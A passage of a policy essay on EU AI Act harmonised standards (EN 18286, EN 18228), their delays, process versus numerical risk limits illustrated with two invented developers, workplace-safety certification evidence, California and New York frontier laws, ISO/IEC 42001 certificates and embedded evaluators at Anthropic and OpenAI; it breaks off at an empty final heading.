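The rejected draft was prEN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to a copy of a Commission page on the Longterm Wiki. ETUC reported that when the enquiry closed at the end of January, the draft had failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. The vote may not have been a protest against the shortcuts, because this draft was almost ready for enquiry when the boards met.

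The countries sent 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed answers, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to go through requests to reconsider them. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes per comment, so most of the editor's answers must have stood without much discussion, which adds to an editor's influence.

Because the enquiry vote was negative, JTC 21 could not skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard took 50 weeks to go from a complete draft to legal force.

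EN 18228, on risk management, matters more to safety researchers and is further behind. The project began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The working group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, and the enquiry began in spring 2026. DIN still lists the standard as a draft, with a German version dated October 2026, and gives no result for the enquiry. That month, the European Parliament listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as under development.

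The Commission cited EN 18286 eight and a half months after the enquiry on that standard closed. If the enquiry on EN 18228 closed in late summer and the remaining steps take as long, the Commission would cite it in about May 2027. A positive vote would bring that date forward, and a second enquiry would delay it considerably.

### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

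Late standards were a main reason for the change, though not the only one. In the regulation's preamble, the legislators also blamed late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the Act, without ranking these causes. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 links the change more directly to standards. Under that proposal, the duties would have started only once standards and other support were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group of systems, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The final law replaced this mechanism with fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

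Fixed dates are better for safety. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could have postponed its duties by prolonging an argument in a working group. Now a late standard leaves companies without guidance but doesn't delay their duties. Some incentive to stall remains, because legislators have postponed the duties once and a company may hope they will do so again.

The sixteen-month delay will also exempt more systems from the rules. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption should matter less for products that their makers constantly update.

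The standards may not arrive in time even for the new dates. Pouget and colleagues thought companies should ideally have them a year before the duties apply. For the first group of systems, that year began on 2 December 2026, and by October the Commission had cited one standard.

None of these standards is specifically about frontier models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for them, according to the European Parliament. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. At that speed, a standard requested today would gain legal force in about May 2030.

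### The proposal to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that aims to reduce the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) lists the main changes. The Commission would:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests
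- clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready
- allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, under certain conditions
- let companies use interim results to help show that they comply
- let other standards organisations contribute

The four-year target wouldn't have helped with the AI Act. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the Commission's request, which is within the target, and it was still late. Clearer deadlines wouldn't have helped much either, since the original deadline was clear and nothing happened when JTC 21 missed it.

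The other changes could matter more to safety researchers. If the EU accepts outside specifications, a consortium or safety organisation could develop a test and have it count towards compliance without waiting for a committee to rewrite it. That would weaken the case for spending 18 months learning committee procedure. Interim results would strengthen it, because the experts who write the first usable draft would influence companies sooner. Common specifications would shift influence from the committees to the Commission, so a researcher would have to persuade Commission officials instead.

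Small businesses have already criticised the proposal, although it promises them a larger role. SMEunited, which represents them in Brussels, warned in a sponsored article, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal risks reducing their role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SMEunited and two other groups used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to call for stronger representation. The Parliament and the EU governments still have to agree on a text, so the reform will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards.

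### Models move faster

Frontier developers release new models every few months. A company that released one every four months would have released seven between the start of work on EN 18228 in April 2024 and the German draft of October 2026. An evaluator might learn very little about the seventh model from a test that was hard for the first.

The technology has also changed faster than the law that the standards support. When JTC 21 first met, ChatGPT's release was more than a year away and the Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the governments added that chapter before the Act became law in 2024. By 2026 they had to amend the Act, partly because AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent had become widespread. Their ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026.

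That amendment was part of the same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties. The whole regulation went from the Commission's proposal to the Official Journal in about eight months, whereas EN 18286 took more than eleven months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. Legislators had a deadline and can't always move this fast, but a researcher shouldn't assume that a standards committee will be quicker just because its subject is technical.

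Some requirements go out of date faster than others. A rule that names a particular benchmark may be obsolete before the formal vote, but requiring developers to set their limit for acceptable risk before testing is as useful for next year's models as for this year's. This supports Roberts and Ziosi's proposal to keep the tests out of the formal standards.

### Slow standards also last

Supporters of joining can reply that standards that are slow to arrive also last a long time. ISO and CEN normally review a standard within five years of publication, and their members then confirm, revise or withdraw it. A revision starts from the existing text. Anyone who wants to remove a sentence has to propose the change and persuade the others, so a sentence that nobody objects to can survive several editions. A researcher who gets a good requirement into the first edition may see it stay in place for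 a decade or more.

Early wording can also spread to other standards. The current text of ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023. ETUC reported that European countries were voting in February 2026 on whether to adopt it as a European standard, though not a harmonised one.

The European Union has built this kind of copying into the amended Act. The preamble calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies covered by both the AI Act and product-specific rules, and says the drafters should base these on the AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal. Makers of machinery can also rely on the AI Act standards until they have their own. For now that means EN 18286, so the choices its working group made in a rush in early 2026 may reappear in standards for quite different products.

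This is a good argument for taking part early, but a vague clause on testing would last just as long and spread just as far as a strict one, and companies that had built their procedures around it would resist a change. The October 2025 measures make such mistakes more likely, because a weak clause can be published even if a country points it out during the enquiry.

They also create an opening for people who missed the first round. CEN and CENELEC said that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version of each fast-tracked standard immediately after publication, beginning with the comments it had put off. A researcher who joins a mirror committee now and needs 18 months to learn the process would be ready in the middle of 2028. That is too late for the first edition of EN 18228, unless it is seriously delayed, but it could be a good time to work on the second.

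## Whether standards about process reduce frontier risk

Getting a clause into EN 18228 helps only if following the standard makes companies' systems safer. That is uncertain because EN 18228 is a process standard. It requires a provider to set a limit on risk but lets the provider choose the limit.

### What the draft of EN 18228 requires

The May 2026 draft sets out a cycle for the provider to follow. The provider establishes what its system is for and how people might misuse it, identifies the hazards, and estimates the risk from each. It compares those risks with its own criteria and adds controls where a risk is too high. Then it judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the whole system, and it keeps collecting information after the system goes on sale.

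In the public sample of the draft, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harm has to be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so damage to a power station counts if it affects people. The provider's own business risks don't count.

Two of the definitions matter for frontier risk. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" can be intentional, so a provider can't ignore criminal use just because its terms forbid it. The definition of "state of the art" is less helpful, because it covers generally accepted good practice and needn't include experimental research. A provider could skip a new test for deceptive behaviour on the grounds that the field hasn't accepted it yet.

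The draft's scope, which StandICT.eu reproduces as an abstract, requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft does not set an acceptable level of risk.

How much freedom this leaves depends on text that isn't freely available. The free sample stops partway through the definitions, before the roughly 32 pages of requirements. DIN sells the full draft from 173.40 euros and took public comments on it until 11 November 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* also let readers view and comment on the draft.

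The table of contents gives some idea of what is in the closed part. About four pages cover setting the criteria for acceptable risk, after a clause on management's policy for doing so. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, but it is informative, meaning that it adds no requirements. A careless limit will be hard to defend if the main text requires providers to justify their limits with evidence, but almost any limit will comply if they only have to write it down.

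### Two developers and one dangerous capability

The AI developers Alder and Birch and all the numbers in this example are invented. Both developers have decided to follow the draft's process for a general-purpose model, although the standard is meant for high-risk systems.

Each company tests its new model and finds that it can break into a poorly defended hospital network without human help. Each estimates that if it releases the model unchanged, there will be a 2% chance per year that an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies.

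Alder had set its limit at 1% per year, so it can't release the model yet. Alder blocks requests for working attack code, gives full access only to security firms it has vetted, and repeats its estimate. The new estimate is 0.5%, so Alder releases the model.

Birch had set its limit at 5%. It explains in its file that skilled criminals can already attack hospitals, and that the same model will help hospitals find their own weaknesses. The 2% estimate is below the limit, so Birch releases the model without the extra safeguards.

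An auditor would have plenty to check at both companies. She could fault Birch if it had chosen 5% after seeing the test results, or if nobody with authority had approved the figure. She could fault Alder if it had added the safeguards and never repeated the estimate. She could fault either company if its estimators knew nothing about cyberattacks, if it had left deliberate misuse out of the analysis, or if it had stopped collecting information on the day of release.

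But she couldn't fault Birch simply for accepting five times as much risk as Alder, because the standard gives no figure to compare with the 5%. She might find Birch's reasons weak and ask for better evidence, and the closed part of the draft may support her in that. If Birch's model were a high-risk system, she could turn to Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Birch would then have to explain why it had left out safeguards that Alder built.

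Developers have even more discretion over the estimate than over the limit. Suppose Birch had also set its limit at 1%, but had estimated its risk at 0.8% because it assumed that few criminals would bother to use its model. It would then meet the same limit as Alder without any safeguards. An auditor with a background in cybersecurity might challenge that assumption, but one who mainly checks management systems probably wouldn't.

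### Why the draft contains no number

A food inspector who checks for lead has an easier job, because food that contains more lead than the standard allows fails, however good the manufacturer's paperwork is. Pouget and colleagues explain that the experts who write such limits can draw on laboratory tests and long experience with the same kinds of product.

Regulators have also set numerical limits on the risk of rare disasters. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The final risk of 0.5% for Alder, the careful company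 in the example, would be 50 times the British limit for a nuclear plant.

An AI committee could copy such a figure into a standard, but nobody today could show whether a model met it. Nuclear engineers trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and forward to its possible consequences. A test of an AI model shows what it can do in a laboratory, but the chance of harm also depends on how many people try to misuse it, how good the defences are, and how much it adds to what attackers could already do. For loss of human control, there are no past accidents to learn from.

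Researchers have begun to develop ways to estimate risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method, which splits an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed with and without AI, and combines the estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method is promising, but many of its inputs are expert guesses, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision. If EN 18228 set the limit at 1% today, people would mostly argue about whether a system's estimated risk was accurate instead of what the limit should be.

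People also disagree about what to measure. Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a competitor's model. If ten companies in turn each add half a percentage point to the existing risk, the total rises by five points even though no company exceeds a one-point limit. A standard could at least make every company use the same baseline.

Limits on test scores are more realistic than limits on risk, and some already exist. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), certification to AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires AI systems to reach benchmarks in quarterly tests. A committee could likewise cap how often a model may comply with requests for help with an attack. An auditor could check whether a model stayed under the cap, but the cap would need frequent updates, and staying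 under it wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

### Company frameworks and international standards

Frontier developers already set limits in their frontier safety frameworks, so a committee that wanted to write stricter rules would have something to build on. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, by Ziosi, James Gealy, Koen Holtman and others, compares five developers' 2025 frameworks with four international documents: ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety, and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

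The two kinds of document agree on a good deal. Both give senior people responsibility for risk, provide for consultation with outsiders, and expect regular updates. The differences are mostly about how specific they are:

| Subject | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to consider | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding any reasonably foreseeable risk |
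| Limits | Capabilities, usually described in words | Criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm |
| Analysis | Mainly tests of the model | Several methods, with attention to gaps in knowledge |
| What happens next | Specific decisions, such as Meta's options to stop development or withhold a release | A wide range of options, including no further action |
| Safeguards | Measures made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | General principles, a plan, and a check on the remaining risk |

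Besides explaining how their test results relate to harm, developers could adopt a rule from the medical device standard ISO 14971. It requires a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device to examine systematically how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. Some AI developers use comparable models to decide which tests a new model needs, but it is unclear from their frameworks whether they systematically examine how the differences between the models could create hazards.

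A procedure for finding risks could also catch risks that fixed lists leave out. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is measurable, among other conditions. Loss of control is hard to measure, so a company could leave it out even though it might be the risk that most needs attention. The standards would require a provider to record the risk first and then deal with the uncertainty.

Committees could adopt several practices from AI companies' safety frameworks that are rare in general standards. Anthropic and Microsoft run quick tests first and investigate further if those show warning signs. Google tries to test a model with the extra tools users are likely to add, so that the results don't understate what the model can do. Some companies also provide for outside stress tests and reporting of serious incidents.

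The comparison covers only documents, so it can't show whether the companies follow them or do more in private. Some of its authors write standards and could be expected to find them useful. Still, its main finding about thresholds fits what Ziosi and colleagues later found in *Open Problems*. They noted that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to stop a release, while others treat it as a trigger for more safeguards. Many leave out any safety margin for errors in testing. Alder and Birch are therefore not very far from reality.

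The American project on frontier risk may be the first formal attempt to combine the two traditions. According to ANSI, it will cover the whole risk management lifecycle, which suggests it will be another process standard. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has endorsed it. Developers can supply the detail that general standards lack, but they also have a reason to prefer a standard that matches what they already do.

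### A specification for red teaming

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is closer to the daily work of safety researchers. The proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, covers how to test systems that take text prompts and generate text, such as chatbots, and how to interpret and document the results. It treats benchmarks and red teaming as complementary. A benchmark scores a system against criteria chosen in advance, while red teamers adapt their prompts to how the system responds.

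Even this specification will have no numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. It will set out what testers have to cover and how to approach the evaluation. Leaving out numbers seems right, because a tester could meet a minimum of 10,000 prompts with small variations on one question, and a specialist might find more problems with fifty good ones.

A company could claim to meet a process standard by spending an afternoon on easy prompts and calling it red teaming. Drafters can make this harder without setting a numerical threshold, for instance by requiring testers to record their expertise, the time they spent, the access they had and the attacks they tried. A reader could then see how weak the test was. Safety researchers are well placed to write this sort of clause.

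The scope has some gaps for frontier risk. It includes only attacks through prompts, not methods such as poisoning a model's training data. A specification for text-to-text systems may not cover an AI agent that operates a computer. The proposal's examples of risk are false statements, toxicity, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, with nothing about weapons or loss of control. But it cites the joint tests by government AI safety institutes, and good rules for interpreting a red-teaming exercise would apply whether the testers were trying to elicit insults or help with a pathogen.

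The testing specification is at an early stage. DIN dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025, and ISO still listed it as newly registered in June 2026, although a working group had prepared a draft. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), SC 42 has also begun preliminary work on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, with Gealy as editor. That work could matter more than the testing specification because its title isn't limited to text.

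### Paperwork and decisions

Critics of process standards worry that companies will produce the documents and carry on as before. Researchers who study environmental management call this symbolic adoption. Ferrón Vilchez (2016) warned that symbolic adoption can increase the number of companies certified to ISO 14001 while making the certificate a less reliable sign of good performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with ISO/IEC 42001, whose certificates confirm that a company has an audited process but not that any particular AI system is safe.

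Symbolic adoption could increase frontier risk. A developer with extensive documentation and a certificate may persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. Preparing the documentation may also take staff away from testing the model.

Defenders can reply that the process forces a company to make decisions it would rather avoid. Birch had to write down that it would accept a 5% chance per year of a patient's death. EN 18228 has clauses on management responsibilities, staff competence and a file of risk records, so somebody senior should have to answer for that figure. A director who would approve a "robust approach to safety" may hesitate to put her name beside a number. If she approves it anyway, an engineer who disagrees has a specific figure to object to, and an investigator can find out later who knew what.

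This reply is convincing for companies whose managers care about the answer or expect someone else to read the file. It is much weaker for other companies, whose managers can sign off on a limit that is easy to meet. Whether the good cases outnumber the bad ones depends on how companies behave, and other industries have decades of experience with this.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Workplace safety is a useful comparison because accidents are common enough to count. OHSAS 18001, which came into effect in 1999 and later became the basis for ISO 45001, required companies to adopt procedures for managing health and safety at work. Like EN 18228, it set requirements about process.

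The most informative studies of OHSAS 18001's effects are Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel's *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024) on the United States, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues' *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (2024) on Denmark, and Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues' *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (2019) on Spain.

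| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, using data from 1995 to 2016 | Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20% |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | Followed 805 certified workplaces and 12,297 similar uncertified ones from 2010 to 2018 | Risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it |
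| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | Compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones in a single survey | No significant difference in minor or serious accidents; more fatal accidents in certified companies |

The American result is the most encouraging. Viswanathan and colleagues compared the change in injuries at certified workplaces with the change at similar uncertified ones, so the effect can't be due only to certified workplaces having always been safer. The sample was fairly small (roughly 300 certified establishments, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*).

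The Danish study used a much larger comparison group and found almost no improvement after certification. A further fall of 20% would have taken the certified workplaces' risk to about 69% of the others', which is below the study's 95% confidence interval for the later period (75% to 97%). Dyreborg and colleagues point out that workplaces may have improved while they were preparing for the certificate, in which case the standard helped, but too early for the study to detect it. It is equally possible that safe workplaces were more likely to apply.

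In the Spanish survey, certified companies had 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, and uncertified ones had 0.046. But certification was more common in dangerous industries, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the work. The survey's design is the weakest of the three for judging cause and effect.

Other research mostly suggests a modest benefit. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and a problem in one part could quickly spread to others. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also cite a study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies in which injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard.

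Published reports of success deserve some suspicion, though. In *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on the environmental standard and concluded that their similar methods tend to produce predictable, optimistic results.

Even a reliable 20% reduction in workplace injuries would not necessarily mean a similar reduction in frontier risk. The companies in the Spanish survey had about 59 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, so a large factory can soon tell whether a new procedure works. An AI developer can't rely on repeated catastrophes to improve its procedures, so it has to learn from substitutes such as test results and near misses. The quality of the testing clauses therefore matters more than it would in a factory.

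The American and Danish studies also both found that certified workplaces were already safer than comparable ones before certification. If AI developers behave the same way, mostly careful companies will volunteer for a demanding process, and Birch may never apply.

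## Whether the standards reach frontier developers through law and audits

Birch, the hypothetical developer with the generous risk limit, will adopt a stricter process only if someone outside the company makes it do so. Legislators can do that by giving legal force to a standard, and customers can do it by asking for a certificate. So far, neither group puts much pressure on the companies that build the most capable models.

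### What JTC 21's standards leave out

The European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act. These articles set requirements for high-risk systems and for their providers' quality management, as well as the procedure for checking that a system conforms. The request does not cover the chapter on general-purpose models, which starts at Article 51.

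In a September 2025 presentation, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, compared the committee's standards with the Code of Practice. The standards apply to all types of AI, late in the value chain, where a company turns a model into a product for a particular use, while the Code applies only to generative AI, early in the chain, where a company builds the model. National standards bodies from about 25 countries decide on the standards, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, decides on the Code. Both are voluntary, and Hallensleben called them "currently distinct".

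The standards can still affect frontier developers. If a frontier developer sells its own software for sorting job applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and can use EN 18228 for that product. A smaller company that builds such software on a frontier model may also ask the model's developer for test results. But those results will be about hiring, and neither company has to find out whether the underlying model can help somebody make a pathogen.

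Other committee members would probably notice if a researcher tried to slip frontier requirements into the high-risk standards, since Hallensleben's slides list "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the committee's problems.

### The Code of Practice

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

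Much of the safety chapter reads like a process standard. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to allocate four internal responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its safety framework. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk.

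The EU's GPAI Code of Practice leaves much to interpret about how companies should allocate responsibility for risk. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which analyses the legal wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities. A JTC 21 working group might have taken two years to produce something similar. Someone who knows how a nuclear operator divides these responsibilities could contribute to such guidance without learning committee procedure. The companies it addresses are also the ones that matter most for frontier risk.

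### What Article 55 would let a standard do

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows the standard would then be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta put itself in that position by refusing to sign the Code.

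The presumption of conformity would be a real gain for developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a standard brings the presumption.

A weak standard could therefore be worse than no standard. If a working group agreed on vague testing requirements for frontier models, a developer could meet them, and the Commission would then have to prove that the developer had broken the law. The word "until" also suggests that developers could no longer rely on the Code once the standard was out, so a text negotiated by dozens of countries and the developers' own experts would replace one that the AI Office controls. Preventing this is a good reason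 to have safety researchers on the committee when that drafting starts.

The EU may not have standards for general-purpose AI models for a long time. Article 40 of the AI Act provides for them, as it does for high-risk systems, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The pace of work on EN 18286 also points to 2030. Bertuzzi added that new technology and changes to the rules could make the standards less relevant by then.

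Someone who joins JTC 21 now to influence standards for frontier models is therefore preparing for a request that the Commission may never make, or may send to ETSI instead. Helping to finish EN 18228 would still teach them the procedure and introduce them to the people involved, but they would have a long wait for any benefit to frontier work.

Meanwhile the Commission is preparing to examine models itself. It has consulted on a draft regulation that would require providers to give it timely access to models, including their source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The draft also sets independence criteria for the outside experts the Commission appoints. Those experts will need test methods, and might take some from a specification such as TS 42119-8,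 but they could equally take them from a government institute.

### What California and New York ask for

American law has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for frontier models, but two states have laws for frontier developers that mention standards. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

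The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or set a minimum number to adopt. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frameworks "must show alignment" with standards, which is stronger than anything in the law.

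Suppose Birch wrote in its framework, "We follow developments in national and international standards and take them into account where appropriate." That would probably satisfy California's law because it describes an approach, though a weak one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, since the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subject. Birch's sentence has no detail, so Birch would risk violating the act once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

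The more useful provision requires a company to follow its own framework. If Alder, Birch's careful competitor, wrote in its framework that it sets its risk limits before testing, as a particular standard requires, that voluntary choice would become legally binding. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

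This gives companies a reason to be vague, since a specific promise like Alder's is much easier to break than an empty one like Birch's. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A fine of 1 million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and the publicity might do the company more harm.

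SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must take account of "similar thresholds used in international standards", so a committee that defined frontier models well could influence which companies the law covers, though only the legislature could change the definitions.

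Both states also let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that imposes equivalent or stricter ones. This resembles the European arrangement but applies only to incident reporting and only to federal documents. To qualify, an ISO standard would first have to be incorporated into federal guidance.

These laws make the INCITS project on frontier risk more attractive to a researcher in the United States. Once the committee finishes that standard, a developer would find it awkward to explain in detail how it handles national standards and leave out the one on frontier risk. Journalists and state officials could compare each company's framework with the standard and ask about the differences. No company would have to adopt the standard, but this is a more direct way for a committee to influence frontier developers than anything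 JTC 21 currently offers.

State officials could require more. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including additional reporting and publication requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it may well use that power.

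Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes a much firmer link between standards and law. The advocacy group wants a federal law under which agencies could start formal standard setting and "hold companies to those standards". It considered New York's bill a better model than California's SB 53 because the bill then barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill's final version replaced its earlier text with transparency rules much closer to California's.

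Even the existing references may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws could conflict with a presidential order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Here "standard" means a single federal policy, which a standards committee would not write.

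### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Developers can also adopt a standard because their business customers ask for it, which probably explains why ISO/IEC 42001 has spread further than most AI standards. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and impacts of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation records which it uses and why it leaves any out.

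A certification body then checks the arrangements by reviewing documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. It issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It builds on the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, adding requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should exclude certifiers who know nothing about AI, but it doesn't equip the rest to evaluate frontier models.

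Each certificate has a scope, which tends to match what customers buy. Amazon announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four cloud services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft's announcement that year covered Microsoft 365 Copilot. A logo on a company's website doesn't show whether the certificate includes the teams that train and test new models, so readers have to check the scope statement.

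Suppose Birch applies for a certificate for its office assistant. The auditor finds a policy, a list of risks, minutes of a management review, and a signed record in which the company accepts a 5% annual chance of a patient's death. She may ask hard questions about that record, but she has little basis for refusing the certificate if Birch followed its own procedure. Nobody tests the model during the audit by asking it to break into a hospital network, and Birch could replace the model a month later and keep the certificate.

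So the certificate provides almost no evidence of what a particular model can do. It also does little for a company's legal position in Europe, where the Commission asked for a separate standard on quality management. In California, a developer could truthfully cite its certificate as an example of incorporating an international standard, but readers would learn very little about catastrophic risk from it.

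### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two leading developers agreed to outside scrutiny that goes well beyond certification. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

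OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. The two developers' arrangements differ from each other, and both differ a great deal from certification:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | A certification body | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
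| What they examine | The management system within the chosen scope | Models, safety practices and internal information | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| What the public gets | A certificate | METR's risk assessments | The assessors' own publications |
| What the company controls | The scope and the choice of certifier | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. That is a considerable concession, but redactions can still remove much of what readers need. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had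 found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are missing, which is more than most audits of AI companies offer, but they still have to take a good deal on trust.

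Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust was misplaced, because METR lacked sufficient independence and staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The post appeared in September, before the details were public. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism. The criticism about authority still stands, because METR's authority comes from an agreement with the company it evaluates, whereas a bank examiner's comes from law.

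### Do the agreements make committee work less useful?

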